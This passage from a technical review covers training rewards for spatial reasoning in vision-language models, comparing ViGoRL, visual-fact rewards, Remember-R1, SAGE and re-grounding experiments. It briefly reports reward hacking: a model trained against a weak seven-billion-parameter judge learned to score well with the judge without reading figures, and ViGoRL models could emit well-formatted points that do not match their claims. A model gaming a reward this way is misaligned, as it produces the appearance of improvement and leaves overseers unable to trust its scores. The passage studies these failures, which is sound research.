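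An answer-only reward discourages false relations more when the answer closely follows the reasoning text. On two-option depth questions, open models usually follow what they wrote, so a false relation normally leads to a wrong answer and earns no reward. This may be why reasoning-tuned models recover most of the accuracy that their base model loses with CoT prompting, though most still score below the base model without CoT. The reward discourages false relations much less when a model can guess the answer from the question's wording, or when a long solution contains many claims and only a few affect the result.

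Xiao and colleagues looked for this problem in geometry. They trained two models with rewards for the format and the final answer, then examined wrong answers on two mathematics tests. Misreading the figure caused 68–78% of the errors. They also compared how accurately each model read 50 figures before and after training. For each model, the results changed on only six problems, and the difference was not significant. They conclude that answer-only training fails to improve perception, but this test could hardly have detected an improvement, because all six changes would have had to favor the same version to reach significance at the 5% level.

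Sarch and colleagues used GPT-4o to label what the reasoning referred to in 300 responses to SAT questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's reasoning referred to an average of 1.4 image regions per question before training and 1.8 after answer-only GRPO. After training, it still never revised an earlier step.

### Tying each step to a point in the image

Sarch and colleagues proposed a remedy called ViGoRL, which attaches the coordinates of a point in the image to every reasoning step. GRPO can reinforce only what a model already does sometimes, so they first had to train the model to include these coordinates.

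They used a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, as a teacher with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible next steps and spends more effort on branches that led to correct answers. This produced about 30,000 reasoning traces from 1,500 questions. Some traces went straight to the answer, while others began with a mistake and then backtracked to correct it. They trained the smaller model on these traces with SFT, then used GRPO to reward correct answers and valid formatting, including valid coordinates.

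The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter model. The margin of error is about 1.5 points on SAT, 2.3 on BLINK and 6 on RoboSpatial.

| Training | SAT (%) | BLINK (%) | RoboSpatial (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 44.4 | 54.4 |
| SFT on answers only | 58.3 | 46.4 | 62.3 |
| Answer-only GRPO | 50.0 | 46.5 | 69.7 |
| ViGoRL without the coordinates | 58.7 | 45.4 | not reported |
| ViGoRL | 62.9 | 48.5 | 67.1 |

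ViGoRL beat answer-only GRPO by 12.9 points on SAT and 2.0 on BLINK, but scored 2.6 points lower on RoboSpatial. The coordinates account for 4.2 points on SAT and 3.1 on BLINK. Most of the gain on SAT came from the teacher's traces, which helped even without coordinates. A version that could also request enlarged crops raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on V\*Bench from 78.0% to 86.4%, though the crops gave it new visual detail.

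The reward does not check whether a point matches the sentence attached to it. Twenty people judged the points and found that 72.8% referred to the region described. The rest did not, so a model can give points in the required format that don't match its sentences. The improvement also did not carry over to the broader tests by Kancheti and colleagues, where ViGoRL-Spatial averaged below its base model.

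### Rewarding correct statements about the image

Xiao and colleagues' method comes closest to rewarding true claims. They kept the Gemini solutions that ended in the right answer, on the assumption that these had also read the figure correctly. A text-only model then extracted the facts about the figure, such as the length of a line. By their own manual check, 96% of these facts were accurate. During GRPO, a judge model checked how many of the facts appeared in each response, and the share it found became an extra reward:

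*r*_v = (number of listed facts the response states correctly) / (number of listed facts)

Suppose a true relation earns an extra 0.5 in the four-response example. The rewards become 1.5, 0, 1 and 0.5, and the advantages become +1.34, −1.34, +0.45 and −0.45. Response 3 still has a positive advantage because of its lucky answer, but it is only about a third of response 1's.

On eight mathematics and general tests, the method beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.4 points, but only part of that gain came from the visual reward. The reward had made models repeat themselves, so Xiao and colleagues added a repetition penalty, which also helped when used without the reward. Adding the visual reward to GRPO with the penalty raised scores by about 1.4 points. In the test on 50 figures, the new model now differed from its base on 12 problems, split 10 to 2, a significant difference.

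With a weak judge of seven billion parameters, the reward rose quickly and then leveled off, and the trained model scored lower than its base model on two of the mathematics tests. The model had apparently learned to earn high scores from the judge instead of reading the figure. The formula also counts only the listed facts that a response states, so adding a false one carries no direct penalty. None of the eight tests focuses on spatial relations.

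### Rewarding attention to the image

*Remember-R1* (2026) aims at visual forgetting and adds three rewards to the one for the correct answer:

- Vocabulary: the response mentions words from a list of visible objects and properties, with more credit for mentions late in the text.
- Memory: the model's attention to the image does not fall over the course of the response.
- Region: its attention to the image falls on the parts that matter for the question.

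The memory reward is *r*_mem = 1 + (*μ*_end − *μ*_start), where *μ*_start and *μ*_end are the average shares of attention on image tokens in the first and last parts of the response. If that share falls from 0.30 to 0.10, the reward is 0.8.

The 3-billion-parameter version was trained on 38,657 examples with labels for the visible items and the relevant regions. The table compares it with the same base model trained with answer-only GRPO.

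| Test | Base model (%) | Answer-only GRPO (%) | *Remember-R1* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 20.90 | 21.05 | 24.68 |
| MathVista | 51.90 | 60.20 | 65.50 |
| LogicVista | 40.49 | 40.79 | 42.95 |
| MMVet | 52.98 | 59.98 | 63.44 |
| MMMB | 80.60 | 80.70 | 80.95 |
| MMStar | 54.73 | 56.20 | 59.54 |
| RealWorldQA | 65.22 | 64.75 | 65.88 |

The average gain over answer-only GRPO is 2.8 points. On RealWorldQA, the only test here that Kancheti and colleagues also counted as spatial, the gain is 1.1 points over GRPO and 0.7 over the base model.

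These rewards may not penalize false spatial relations. A response that states "K is in front of F" when F is in front still mentions both shapes, and the model may be attending to the right region, so the response could earn as much from all three rewards as one that states the true relation. The result supports the idea that long reasoning benefits from continued attention to the image, but it doesn't address false relations.

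### Rewarding consistent answers

A different approach checks a model's answer about an image against its answer about the mirror image. If a cup is to the left of a box, it must be to the right once the picture is flipped. *Self-Evolving Spatial Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Geometric Logic Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method called SAGE based on this idea. SAGE also uses other changes with predictable effects, such as turning the picture upside down, reordering the options or negating the question.

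During GRPO, the model answers both the original and the changed version. Each response gets a reward for being correct and a bonus for agreeing with the responses to the other version. The bonus counts a pair only if both answers are right, so a model can't get it by being consistently wrong. With the reported settings, the bonus for a correct response is 0.3 times the share of responses to the changed version that are correct, or 0.225 if three of four are right.

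The model also proposes new changes as code, and a program checks that they run properly. SAGE then favors changes that the model handles correctly in one version but not the other, and drops those the model has mastered.

SAGE used 10,000 training examples and improved results on most of six video benchmarks and seven spatial ones, including VSI-Bench, CV-Bench and MindCube. A model that answers from its language prior will tend to give the same answer to both versions of a left/right question, so it can get only one right. This makes the bonus harder to earn without using the image than the vocabulary and attention rewards. The bonus still depends only on the answers, so a false sentence in the reasoning isn't penalized if it doesn't change the answer.

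### Closed models with their own reasoning fixed

These rewards are all meant to improve what the model writes. Another possibility is re-grounding, in which the model checks the image again when it answers, after writing its reasoning. Open models barely do this. Zhang tested six closed models for it on 150 questions from his hard set of overlapping shapes and 150 from the cue set.

As in his tests of open models, he kept each model's own reasoning the same and swapped the picture. This time, he gave the reasoning back as the model's earlier reply and asked for the option letter in a new message. He used the lowest reasoning setting each model's interface accepted. The table gives the image effect, where 100 points means the answer always follows the picture. For comparison, the first column gives the effect when the model reasoned about each picture from scratch.

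| Model | Hard set, fresh reasoning | Hard set, reasoning fixed | Cue set, reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.3 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 58.0 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| HY4 | 44.0 | 4.1 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.3 | 2.7 | 12.8 |

The first three models followed the new picture as strongly as if they had written nothing. Claude Opus 5.5 explicitly noted the correction in 8% of its replies to swapped pictures on the hard set and 33% on the cue set. The other three followed their own text, much as open models do. When Zhang also removed conclusions from the middle of sentences, their effects on the cue set rose to between 21 and 25 points, far below the 81 to 100 points they reached with fresh reasoning.

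The models that ignored the swapped picture were exactly the ones he had queried with reasoning off. Claude Opus 5.5 used hidden reasoning on every question with a swapped picture, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 145 of 150 in the hard set. Gemini 4 Argon does not report its reasoning. Re-grounding could therefore come from a short stretch of hidden reasoning at the answer step, which would let the model look at the picture again, rather than from differences in how the models were built.

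The evidence from GPT-6 Astra is mixed. In 59 pairs of questions from the cue set, it used no hidden reasoning for either picture, and it followed the picture every time. In the five pairs from the hard set where it also used no hidden reasoning, it gave the same answer to both pictures. Neither result is conclusive, because the model chose when to skip reasoning and probably did so on easier questions. A fair test would run the same model with reasoning on and off.

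A model that follows a swapped picture may still fail to correct its own errors. On 17 of the hard-set questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had written a relation that was false for the original picture. Its image effect on those questions was −52.9 points, compared with +90.2 on the 133 where its relation was true. An effect this negative means that it kept its false answer for the original picture in at least nine of the 17 cases, and abandoned its relation in at least nine when the swapped picture made that relation true.

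Zhang concludes that the model detects that the picture has changed but does not correct a relation that was false from the start. The model may instead have misread the overlap in both versions, since it had already misread these pictures once.

### Blocking the sentence that changes the answer

Zhang also tried to stop false relations while the model was writing, without using the correct answers. His commit-sentence gate records the model's direct answer, then checks how probable that answer is after each sentence of the reasoning. If a sentence lowers the probability from 0.5 or more to below 0.5, the gate discards it and samples up to four replacements. It keeps the first replacement that leaves the direct answer the most probable. If none does, it adds no replacement.

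He ran the gate on four open models and three sets of drawings, for 12 comparisons. In the six where CoT had significantly lowered accuracy, the gate recovered 9.8 to 21.8 points. But it never significantly beat direct answering. Its scores ranged from 6.4 points below direct answering to 0.6 above, and were significantly lower in five of the 12 comparisons.

This follows from the gate's design, which protects the direct answer whether or not it is right. The gate discarded 59–96% of the cases in which CoT would have corrected a wrong direct answer. Where CoT had improved accuracy, the gate scored 2.9 to 5.0 points below CoT because it restored the "lower is closer" shortcut. It also used 2.5 to 5 times as many tokens as ordinary CoT, and far more than simply asking for the direct answer.

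Another rule was based on how strongly the direct answer favored one option. It improved four of seven models by 1.1 to 2.5 points on the main pool, but no gain was significant on the second pool, the questions from BLINK and 3DSRBench.

### Training the answer step

None of Zhang's methods without training beat direct answering on average, so he fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B to look at the image again before answering. He drew new pairs of scenes, with either the overlap reversed or the whole scene mirrored, and had the model write reasoning about them. He then removed the conclusions from the reasoning and trained the model to give the option letter that matched the picture it was shown, even when the reasoning contradicted it. The training applied only to the answer letter, not the reasoning.

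He compared two versions, each with 5,040 examples. In the matched version, every piece of reasoning came with the picture it described, so the text contradicted the picture only when the model had made a mistake, in 13.3% of examples. In the contradicting version, each piece of reasoning came with both pictures of a pair, in separate examples, so the text contradicted the picture in half of them.

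| Measure | Before training | Matched version | Contradicting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image effect, objects pasted onto photographs (points) | 2.9 | 51.7 | 58.9 |
| Image effect, mirrored photographs (points) | 1.3 | 90.7 | 93.4 |
| CoT minus direct answering, main pool (points) | −3.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Direct accuracy, 4,015 questions on natural images (%) | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| Direct accuracy, second pool (%) | 70.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 |

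Training on drawings alone made the model use the image when answering questions about photographs. With the reasoning held fixed, the image's effect on the answer rose from 1.3 points to more than 90 on the mirrored photographs. The two versions did almost equally well, so a modest share of the model's own mistakes was enough to teach it not to rely on its text without checking the image.

The contradicting model also had drawbacks. When Zhang replaced the mirrored photographs with plain gray images, the matched model still followed its written relation 95.9% of the time, which is sensible when the text is the only evidence. The contradicting model did so only 57.1% of the time, so it had learned to discount its text in general. The second pool included 469 questions that the untrained model had answered correctly both ways. On these questions, with the original reasoning held fixed, accuracy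 fell from 98.9% to 96.2% for the matched model and to 92.8% for the contradicting model.

Accuracy did not rise on the second pool. The table shows small drops there, but the drop for the contradicting version is within the margin of error, and the drop for the matched version is smaller still. The mirrored photographs use the same question template as some of the training drawings, so the large effect on them shows transfer to a new kind of picture but doesn't show whether the training transfers to a new kind of question. The experiment covers only one model and questions with two options.

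The trained model is about equally accurate with and without CoT, so re-grounding stopped the reasoning from hurting accuracy but didn't make it useful. This is what one would expect, since the training didn't target the spatial relations stated in the reasoning. For CoT to beat direct answering, the text has to add something the model can't read directly from the image. Zhang proposes combining re-grounding with rewards for true intermediate claims, which would target both the errors in the text and the model's reliance on it.
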